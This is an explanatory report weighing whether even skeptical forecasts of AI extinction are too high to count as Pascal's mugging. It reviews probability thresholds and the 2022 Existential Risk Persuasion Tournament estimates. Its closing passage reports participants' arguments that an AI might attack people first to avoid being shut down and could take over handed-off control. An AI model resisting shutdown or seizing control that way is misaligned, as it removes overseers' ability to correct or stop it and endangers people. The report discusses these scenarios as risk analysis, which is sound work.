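# Are even skeptics' estimates of AI catastrophe too large to be Pascalian?

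## What is the Pascal's mugging charge, and what is the reply from the numbers?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger asks for a little money, promising a vast reward for paying or threatening a vast harm for refusing. The listener is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But if the listener multiplies the tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth by the size of the reward or harm, the listener seems obliged to pay, which looks absurd.

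Critics of work to prevent AI catastrophe say the case for that work rests on the same calculation, a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous stake. Defenders usually answer that the probability is not tiny, which this report calls "the reply from the numbers". Even a group of forecasters who mostly doubt the danger put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.38 percent, and AI researchers in surveys give several percent for roughly similar outcomes.

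### Expected value and the mugger

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue team can save five people for certain, or try a plan that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The safe plan has an expected value of 5 lives saved and the risky plan has 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so a team that goes by expected value takes the risk. Many people would accept that, but they are less comfortable when the probability shrinks and the number of lives grows to make up for it. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 trillion lives also has an expected value of 10.

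Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high, and the mugger's number has one more arrow.

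A bigger threat should be less believable, but Yudkowsky saw that on a standard formal account its probability can shrink far more slowly than its payoff grows. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by only a few bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor, while the number of victims grows so much that the previous number is negligible by comparison. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a Bible's length of zeros and then a 1, he wrote, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3.

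The usual answer to Pascal's original wager doesn't help either. A doubter can counter one god's infinite reward with a rival god's infinite reward, and the two cancel. But the mugger's payoffs are finite, and finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He was worried about a machine built to follow the formula.

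The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a short dialogue. At first, Pascal allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the contents of his wallet, but refuses to give the same odds for a promise of 2,000 times the contents. The mugger then claims magic powers and, before naming a reward, asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

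If Pascal makes a mistake, it is fixing the probability before he hears the promise. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) let him try again. This time he says that his chance of receiving *x* happy days is 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000). This keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day however large *x* becomes, so he has no reason to hand over his wallet. The mugger then says that for a promise of *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same, and the expected reward again grows without limit. Pascal can answer with odds that fall exponentially, but then the mugger accuses him of choosing his probabilities to get the result he wants. Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that equally improbable rewards may await Pascal if he *keeps* his wallet, and these offset the mugger's offer.

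### The charge against AI risk work

In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (August 2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews reported for Vox on a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints the answer he commonly got when he asked people there about AI. Even if the chance of reducing AI risk is very, very small, they told him, "infinitesimally increasing the odds that 10^52 people in the future exist" saves more lives than poverty relief ever could. Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything."

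The figure of 10⁵² is Bostrom's estimate of how many hundred-year lives the future could hold if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains on computers. In a passage that Matthews quoted, Bostrom gives the estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct and considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives, far more than any charity that treats living people could save.

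Matthews also complained that people make up the probabilities. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, might lower the chance of doom by 10⁻¹⁷, or by a number with almost fifty more zeros after the decimal point. The donation saves 10³⁵ expected lives in the first case and a negligible fraction of one in the second, and he had no faith that anybody could tell the two cases apart.

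Other critics make the comparison in different ways. In Bram Cohen's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, the mugger claims to be an alien, and Cohen responds by asking for evidence and saving the money in case a real alien turns up later. He then turns to AI "doomsaying". In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophical dialogue, the mugger wants a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, together with the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action affects it. This version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to believe in magic.

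A milder complaint often accompanies the charge. Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, grants that superintelligent machines pose some danger but says that many other risks this century are more pressing and more probable. This is a dispute about priorities, because a risk can rank below others and still be far too likely to count as Pascalian.

### The reply in steps

Issawiki's short page *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives what it calls the standard resolution: some people call 1 percent a very small probability, but a Pascal's mugging involves astronomically small ones, and AI risk is more like 1 percent. This reply has three steps, and each can fail for different reasons.

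1. **A gamble is Pascalian only if its probability is below some threshold.** A Pascalian probability is one so small that many people think it should not drive a decision, however large the stake. How small is that?
2. **Even the lowest credible estimates of AI catastrophe are above any reasonable threshold.** That depends on what superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) have estimated and how well they have done since, on what surveys of AI researchers show, on how low the lowest estimates go, and on whether the numbers change with the wording of the question. The word "credible" needs watching too, since the reply may assume the very estimates that objectors dispute.
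3. **So work against AI catastrophe is not a Pascalian gamble.** This follows only if the chance of catastrophe is the right probability to look at, rather than, say, the chance that the work makes a difference.

Even people who take the original puzzle seriously can find the idea of a threshold somewhat appealing. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to ignore some probabilities, though the writer admits that a bit of arbitrariness remains. The writer also complains about a "bastardized" use of "Pascal's mugging" that covers any argument from low odds and huge stakes. A critic who applies the phrase that loosely to AI catastrophe has not yet claimed that its probability is below any particular threshold.

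### Early versions of the reply

The first half of the reply predates the dispute over AI charities. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky observed that people invoked "Pascal's Wager" as soon as anyone mentioned a big payoff. He argued that the wager fails because the probability is tiny and equally tiny probabilities offer the opposite payoff for the same act, not because the payoff is large. He thought his opponents saw a large payoff, reasoned that the argument would go through even if the probability were tiny, and concluded from this that the probability was tiny. His examples were cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and the possibility that physics allows an infinite future. The same point applies to AI, but it only removes a bad reason for thinking the probability is small. Showing that the probability is large requires separate evidence.

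Matthews's article drew several replies. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* concedes that he reasonably recognised a Pascal's mugging in what the conference-goers told him, but says that MIRI had disowned that line of argument years before.

In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander counted Matthews's smaller number as 10⁻⁶⁶ and said that nothing is ever that improbable. He imagined a researcher who has just won the Powerball lottery twice in a row and is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence. On the day a presidential election ends in an exact tie between Trump and Sanders, the researcher is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. Alexander put the chance of all that at 10⁻⁶⁵, so accepting 10⁻⁶⁶ means believing that a $1,000 donation is ten times less likely to avert disaster than these coincidences are.

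The argument is funny, and it is a good one against picking numbers at random, but it doesn't clear AI risk of the Pascal's mugging charge. The number Alexander did not reject, 10⁻¹⁷, is ten times smaller than the odds Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. Alexander said that the AI risk movement neither depends on Pascalian arguments nor uses them very often, but he offered no larger figure, and he added that it takes a real stretch to find numbers on which Bostrom's argument fails. Elsewhere on Slate Star Codex, he argued that AI risk was neglected. He wrote that Floyd Mayweather had earned ten times more from a single boxing match than everyone in history had spent on AI risk, so people who already accept the danger can hardly be sure that looking into it would be a waste.

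The larger figure came from a December 2015 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (Wiblin, 2015). Wiblin wrote that most people in the field think their chances of affecting the outcome are "entirely macroscopic", like a voter's chance of swinging an election. Such a person might believe that there is a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within 100 years and a 30 percent chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem. They might also believe that a team of five, working for their whole careers, would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30 percent, or 0.3 percentage points. On these assumptions, the team has a 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.03 percent chance of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006 percentage points, about 1 in 17,000.

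Wiblin was happy for readers to call these inputs far too optimistic, as long as they argued about the inputs. His example therefore shows how one can argue for AI safety without relying on an astronomical payoff, but leaves open whether the inputs are right. It also concerns the chance of making a difference, which *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a later forum post, treats as the number that matters. One commenter told Wiblin that critics would inevitably keep talking about muggings while the field's most prominent academic, Bostrom, made Pascal-like arguments in public. That seems fair, since the people Matthews met had made the argument he attacked, and the existence of a better argument doesn't make his criticism of theirs wrong.

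More recent versions drop the calculation and start from the chance of disaster. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, asked how likely human extinction is in the next decade, gave answers of 10, 20, 50 and sometimes 99 percent. The writer's own guess is "maybe 1%". The post argues that neither 10 percent nor 1 percent is Pascalian, because people reason about chances of that size all the time. For example, about 1 percent of people in the United States are in prison or jail. A commenter replied that the tiny probability in the charge is the probability that the future will contain septillions of people, not the probability of extinction, and that a high risk of extinction soon makes the first probability even smaller.

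### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Writers on both sides switch between three kinds of disaster. *AI extinction* means that AI causes human extinction by a stated date. *AI catastrophe* has no settled meaning, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, it meant that AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. *Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify even if it killed no one. The podcast Bio(un)ethical, in *#18 David Thorstad*, uses this broad sense when it describes existential risks as threats that could "permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future".

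The texts shift between existential catastrophe and extinction. Bostrom wrote of reducing "existential risk", and one sentence later Matthews restated this as a claim about "extinction". *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, a question-and-answer page, argues that "disaster" is plausible, describes it as humanity "being wiped out", and then switches to "existential catastrophe" in a footnote.

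Confusing the three outcomes does limited harm to the probabilities if the figure is for extinction. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, and unless it were very slow, it would also meet the tournament's definition of catastrophe. A forecaster who gives 0.38 percent for extinction should therefore give at least about that much for the other two. But a probability for either of those doesn't set a minimum for extinction, and a survey answer about existential catastrophe may be mostly about futures in which people survive.

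The 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's calculation are lost only if humanity loses its long future. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would be the worst event in history, but it might leave that future intact, so we can't multiply its probability by 10⁵².

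## How small must a probability be to count as Pascalian?

The idea of ignoring tiny probabilities is about three centuries old and began with the St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8 and so on). The total is infinite, so a player who goes by expected value should pay any price to play once, even though the chance of winning no more than $4 is three in four.

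One early answer was that extra money matters less to people the more they already have. That works for dollars, but the puzzle comes back if the prizes are in units of whatever the player ultimately values. Bernoulli gave another answer, that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (translation quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

The game is a poor guide to where the threshold should go, because very different thresholds give plausible prices. If we ignore every outcome rarer than 1 in 10,000, only the first thirteen flips count and the game is worth about $13. If we ignore only outcomes rarer than 1 in 2 quadrillion, the first fifty flips count and it is worth about $50. The threshold matters much more in a Pascal's mugging, because the mugger can make the stake as large as he likes.

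### The proposed thresholds

The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold in a 1777 essay (translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He based it on a risk that sensible people already ignore, the risk of dying today. His mortality tables put the odds at 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours, and he held that a healthy man of that age does not fear dying before tomorrow. Since people fear death more than anything else, Buffon reasoned, no chance this small should worry them or give them hope. He rounded the figure to 1 in 10,000.

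Buffon applied the rule to a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks, and concluded that a man who buys a ticket has no reason to hope. He suggested offering a man who hopes anyway, and buys a ticket every day, an even bet that he will die before he wins.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, liked Buffon's method but thought his number was too high. In a letter of 1762, he pointed out that some of the men who die on a given day are already ill and do fear dying. He thought the principle led to something more like 1 in 100,000. Buffon admitted that his tables mixed the sick with the healthy, but doubted that the correction should be nearly that large. The mathematician Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768 by similar reasoning. Kosonen reports that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and that Condorcet thought this difference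 worried nobody.

The best-known modern proposal is Bradley Monton's 2019 paper *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes end up, needlessly and with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He thinks they should instead treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. According to Kosonen, his threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton also thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, so people can differ about it without being mistaken.

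Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of 1 in a million or more as Pascalian. Unlike Buffon and Monton, he doesn't name a level below which people should ignore a risk. A probability of 1 in 10 billion seems "reasonably pascalian" to him, and he allows that quite different rules might apply at 10⁻⁶⁰.

A fourth approach, in Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), uses stochastic dominance instead of a fixed probability threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose that we judge options by the total value of the resulting world, and are very unsure how much value the world will contain regardless of what we choose. Tarsney shows that many gambles with higher expected value than a safe option then stochastically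 dominate it, so we should take them. But a gamble does not dominate if its advantage rests on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff, and we may turn it down. How small that chance must be depends on how unsure we are and on what the safe option is worth. Tarsney's rough practical figure is 1 in a billion.

| Probability | Odds | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10⁻³ | about 1 in 260 | For comparison: superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction by 2100 |
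| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | Buffon: ignore a chance this small |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli's correction of Buffon |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet: ignore a chance this small |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million | Lewis: not Pascalian at or above this |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a billion | Tarsney: around here, people may decline the gamble |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton: ignore anything smaller, as Kosonen reports |
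| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 10 quadrillion | The odds that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger |
| 10 to the minus several million | no name for it | Yudkowsky's "Bible's length of zeros" |

The superforecasters' estimate is about 38 times Buffon's threshold, which is itself 200 billion times Monton's. If thresholds were all that mattered, the estimate would clearly be too large to be Pascalian.

The smallest figures make it harder to solve the original puzzle with a threshold. Monton's threshold excludes Bostrom's mugger by a factor of only five. If Pascal had guessed 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger would be above the threshold and Pascal would have to take him seriously. It's hard to believe that so much should depend on such a guess. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, thought there were usually "no good theoretical reasons" for choosing one very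 small cut-off over another.

### Lewis's argument from safety practice

Lewis chooses 1 in a million because people routinely guard against risks about that small, and others call them prudent for doing so.

Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, which he translates into a chance of perhaps 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 on a typical flight. Airlines prepare for it anyway. Airliners have more than one engine and can reach a nearby airport if one stops. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan how they will respond if one happens during take-off.

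The chance of a fatal crash from engine failure is much smaller still. The most recent cases Lewis could find were from the 1990s, and given the millions of flights each year, he treats 1 in a million flights as a comfortable upper bound. Each precaution removes only part of that risk, since a pilot who skipped the briefing would probably manage anyway. Yet most people admire a pilot who trains hard for an emergency that will probably never come, and don't think she has fallen for a Pascal's mugging.

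Official limits are even lower. Aviation guidelines call for deadly failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability on the order of 1 in a billion or less per hour of operation. That is a thousandth of Lewis's figure, and engineers calculate failure probabilities to show that their designs meet the aviation limit.

Lewis's other main example is asteroid defence. He puts the chance that a "planet killer" hits the Earth at around 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century, and lower now that astronomers have searched for the largest asteroids and found none on a collision course. They are still searching, and people have recently tested ways to prevent a collision. Lewis thinks most people are glad that someone is doing this.

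### Are the precautions rational, or only customary?

Buffon also argued from ordinary behaviour, but his threshold was a hundred times higher than Lewis's. People ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, yet they pay for precautions against crashes that happen less than once in a million flights. If what people do shows what is reasonable, it seems to support both ignoring small risks and guarding against even smaller ones.

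The historian Edward Gibbon found the flaw in Buffon's version. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), he wrote that our calm about dying today is "the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether we would be perfectly easy if our name were on one of ten thousand tickets in a public lottery to choose a victim for immediate death. The risk is the same in both cases, but in the lottery we are aware of it.

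Buffon had anticipated a similar objection. If a friend leaves a large sum of money with us, we write a note recording it the same day, as though we might die overnight. Buffon answered that we do this out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, not because we fear death. But the note can give the owner peace of mind only because we might die.

Gibbon's objection applies less to Lewis's examples than to Buffon's. Aircraft designers have thought at length about engine failure and have good records of how often it happens, so their precautions are not just a habit.

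The problem with the aviation comparison is that aviation repeats the same gamble millions of times. If a fleet flies 100 million hours a year, a rate of one deadly failure per million hours means about a hundred disasters a year, while one per billion hours means about one a decade. A regulator who sets the limit is choosing between those two totals, and neither is a tiny probability. The case for expected value is also strongest here, because the average result over many similar gambles is very likely to be close to the expected one. Human extinction can happen at most once, so its results can't average out in this way.

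The stakes also differ. An airliner carries at most a few hundred people, so a small precaution can be worthwhile without any appeal to an astronomical payoff. Someone can think seat belts are worth wearing and still refuse to make large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous good.

Asteroid defence is the better comparison on both counts, because a planet killer would be a single event with the whole future at stake. But public approval also counts for least here, since people may like the idea without having asked what else the money could do. Lewis grants this, and says that perhaps asteroid researchers should work on something else and airlines spend too much on safety. But if so, the reason is that the benefit multiplied by its probability is less than the cost. Lewis's point is that we have to do that calculation for these risks, whereas we could dismiss a gamble that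 is Pascalian in principle without it.

That seems right to me as far as a pure threshold goes.

Under a rule to ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000, however much is at stake, a pilot could skip the engine-failure drill before most flights. This is a good reason to reject the rule. Examples like this give much weaker support to spending heavily on a one-in-a-million chance of saving the future.

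### Slicing one risk into many

The pilot's case also depends on counting one flight at a time. The chance of an engine failure is far higher over a whole career, and a probability threshold alone doesn't determine whether to apply it to a single flight or to the career.

Lewis estimates the risk of an everyday act, crossing the road without looking. He assumes about 2,000 injuries a year in the United Kingdom, a population of 70 million, and one crossing per person per day. This gives roughly 25.6 billion crossings a year, so the risk of injury per crossing is about 8 in 100 million. If not looking makes an injury a hundred times more likely, the risk rises to about 8 in a million.

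By Buffon's standard, we can ignore the risk of injury from one careless crossing. But someone who crosses carelessly once a day for 70 years makes about 25,600 crossings and, at the same risk each time, has about an 18 percent chance of at least one injury. If everybody in the country did this, there would be 200,000 injuries a year instead of 2,000. If we instead divide one careless crossing into ten strides, each stride carries a risk of less than 1 in a million, which is below Lewis's threshold as well as Buffon's.

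The road is the same in each of these calculations. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the recommendations of theories with a threshold inevitably depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Buffon's own example has the same problem. A daily risk of 1 in 10,190 comes to about 3.5 percent over a year, and a man of 56 would be making a mistake if he put off making a will because he treated surviving each day as certain.

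The risk of a catastrophe can also be divided into tiny probabilities. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen considers the chance that a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. That chance may be tiny, as may the chance for the next hour, but anyone who ignored the risk in every hour would ignore the whole risk, which she says would be mad. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is only about 1 in 20,000 a year, or half of Buffon's threshold.

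Summing a remote risk over a long period can make it look large. At Lewis's rates, the chance of a planet-killer impact over the next million years is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

We can divide a risk among people as well as over time. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible. If each person ignores that chance, the shot counts as good for everyone, even though the bullet will very probably hit someone.

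Lewis responds by loosening his rule, so that a risk does not count as Pascalian if it reaches 1 in a million on "at least one reasonable way to slice it". This handles the road example, because a lifetime is a reasonable period for judging a habit. But the rule then depends mostly on what counts as "reasonable", since almost any steady risk will reach 1 in a million over a long enough period.

### Repairs to the threshold

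Philosophers who want to discount small probabilities have tried to fix the slicing problem. The simplest version of their view, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, is to assume that outcomes with probabilities below the threshold won't happen and then maximise expected utility as usual. Even without slicing, this view implies that a free lottery ticket with a minute chance of a prize is exactly as good as no ticket, although the ticket can only help. Using the ignored outcomes as tie-breakers fixes this case, but Kosonen shows that the revised view leads to the same kind of mistake in more complicated cases.

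Counting equally good outcomes as a single outcome, and adding up their probabilities, may not stop the slicing. The pandemic at 14:30 is slightly better than the pandemic at 13:30, because an extra hour of civilisation is worth something. Every second of delay could add a little value, so the slices would still be very thin.

*Tail discounting* does better. We rank all the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best and ignore only a small amount of probability at each end, so it doesn't matter how finely we divide the outcomes in between. Kosonen explains in an interview that near-term human extinction would probably be in the middle even if it were very unlikely, provided that the chances of something worse and of something better are both high enough. In that case, we would not ignore it under tail discounting.

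But tail discounting has a serious fault of its own, which is that it can lead someone to pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen uses an example with two lottery tickets against a closely related view. Ticket A pays a fortune for guessing all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose the chance of guessing seven is below the threshold and the chance of guessing at least five is above it, so A is worth nothing and B is worth something. You hold B, and you know that if you get at least five numbers right, someone will offer to swap it for A.

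If that happens, seven correct numbers will no longer be so improbable, and you will want to swap. But holding B and swapping it after five correct numbers pays out in the same cases as A, which you now consider worthless. So before the draw you would pay to have the offer cancelled, even though you could decline it and keep B for free.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore either leads to verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. According to Cibinel, the problem remains even if the threshold varies with the context.

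Another objection is that if the threshold is a sharp line just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough payoff beats any finite good we could have for certain, while a slightly smaller chance counts for nothing. Kosonen says a vague threshold may make this somewhat less troubling. Even with a vague threshold, we would still have to decide whether to measure probabilities per hour or per century.

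*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* instead proposes that a person can ignore an event if they should expect it to happen less than once in their lifetime. This rule fixes the period over which to measure the probability, but it is far too permissive about disasters. The careless pedestrian should expect about 0.2 injuries in 70 years, so the rule would let them keep crossing without looking. Human extinction can happen only once, so its expected number of occurrences is below one, and the rule would let people ignore it, unless it is certain. A cautious person could choose a cut-off lower than one, but then the cut-off is arbitrary again.

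Slicing a risk into tiny probabilities is less of a problem for Hiller and Hasan, who think that offsetting possibilities defeat the mugger, because their solution doesn't depend on the size of the probability. Their mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any particular quadrillionth of a second, and that each of these chances is vanishingly small. Pascal still shouldn't ignore them, because stepping away makes every one of them smaller and no opposing possibility offsets that benefit. Their solution is probably the most attractive of the repairs, but it doesn't provide a threshold below which a probability counts as Pascalian. To use it against work on AI risk, a critic would have to argue that the work is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, not just that the probability is small.

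### Does the evidence matter more than the size?

*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that rounding very small probabilities down to zero can be reasonable because the evidence is often too coarse to support any definite number. It accepts that an ordinary threshold faces strong objections, including that it is arbitrary and gives poor advice about choices between options that all fall below it. On this view, the threshold for rounding down should vary with the subject. For example, long records of engine failures can support a much smaller probability than someone's impression of a stranger in an alley can.

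The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell goes further and says that a probability can be as small as you like without being Pascalian, if it has robust support. Suppose that good statistical models, built on extensive observation of the sky, gave a new asteroid-tracking programme a 1 in a trillion chance of averting extinction. Chappell would accept that figure and act on it. He proposes that Pascalian probabilities are the ones that people have more or less made up and that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He still accepts that a probability above Lewis's threshold of 1 in a million isn't Pascalian, even without robust support. Lewis agrees that weak evidence matters, but he would rather account for it in the estimate itself. He thinks someone who finds AI catastrophe outlandish should cut their estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then treat the result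 like any other probability. If we cut the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by a factor of a thousand, we get about 4 in a million, which is still above Lewis's threshold.

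## What did superforecasters estimate, and how well have they done since?

The 0.38 percent figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the tournament to collect probabilities for nuclear, biological and AI disasters from people with good forecasting records and from experts on those subjects. The institute also wanted to see whether the two groups could change each other's minds.

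### How the tournament worked

Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers in a companion post on AI, but that must be a slip, because her own table of medians includes answers from 88 superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI disasters.

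The superforecasters had earned the title mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Nobody had tested them on anything like a forecast for 2100. Three months before the tournament began, its organisers called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

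The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them while discussing the questions in teams. Each team wrote a summary of the arguments raised.

Accuracy was difficult to reward, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction and a forecast for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay for it. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they were scored on how well they predicted the others. For example, someone who put the risk at 5 percent but expected most superforecasters to say 0.4 percent could report both numbers, and only the second would affect the score. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

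There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones. If it does, the true risk may be lower than 0.38 percent. The median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). But Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other at length, so their high scores may show only that they know each other's views.

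Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months, despite financial incentives. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

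### The estimates

Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

AI reducing the world's population below 5,000 counted as extinction, and AI killing more than a tenth of it counted as catastrophe.

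The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause any disaster this large. The experts' figure for catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters'. But if we divide each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure, superforecasters gave such a disaster roughly an 18 percent chance of killing nearly everyone and experts gave it about 25 percent, which isn't very different. (This is only a rough guide, since a ratio of medians need not match what any one person believed.)

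In *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast by Rodriguez and Harris, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, Ezra Karger, recalls the AI extinction estimates as 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. He probably misspoke, because the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives those figures as the medians for extinction from *any* cause. Quoting them as AI figures overstates the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of more than two.

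The experts may also have been more worried than other experts. Commenters on the announcement, citing the full report, noted that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figures are therefore better for answering the Pascal's mugging charge without relying on people who were already concerned about AI.

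Superforecasters thought AI was by far the most likely cause of human extinction. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.074 percent from nuclear weapons, a fifth of the AI figure, and 0.0043 percent from natural causes. They thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of catastrophe, at 4 percent.

The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They evidently didn't think AI risk was so far-fetched that it should get nothing. However, they couldn't choose any other use for the money, so their answers don't show that they thought it was well spent.

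### Why superforecasters gave low figures

The teams' written summaries combine arguments from both groups, but the case for a low number is fairly clear. Participants who made it argued that killing everyone would be very hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by using resources to hunt them down. They also expected that people would defend themselves, governments would regulate dangerous systems, and nobody would put an AI in charge of critical infrastructure if that looked risky. Some doubted that AI would become capable enough this century, because progress might stall without new breakthroughs and earlier predictions of advanced AI had been poor.

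Participants on the other side argued that an AI might attack first to stop people from shutting it down, that companies would hand over control because it was efficient, and that an AI would need to succeed only once.

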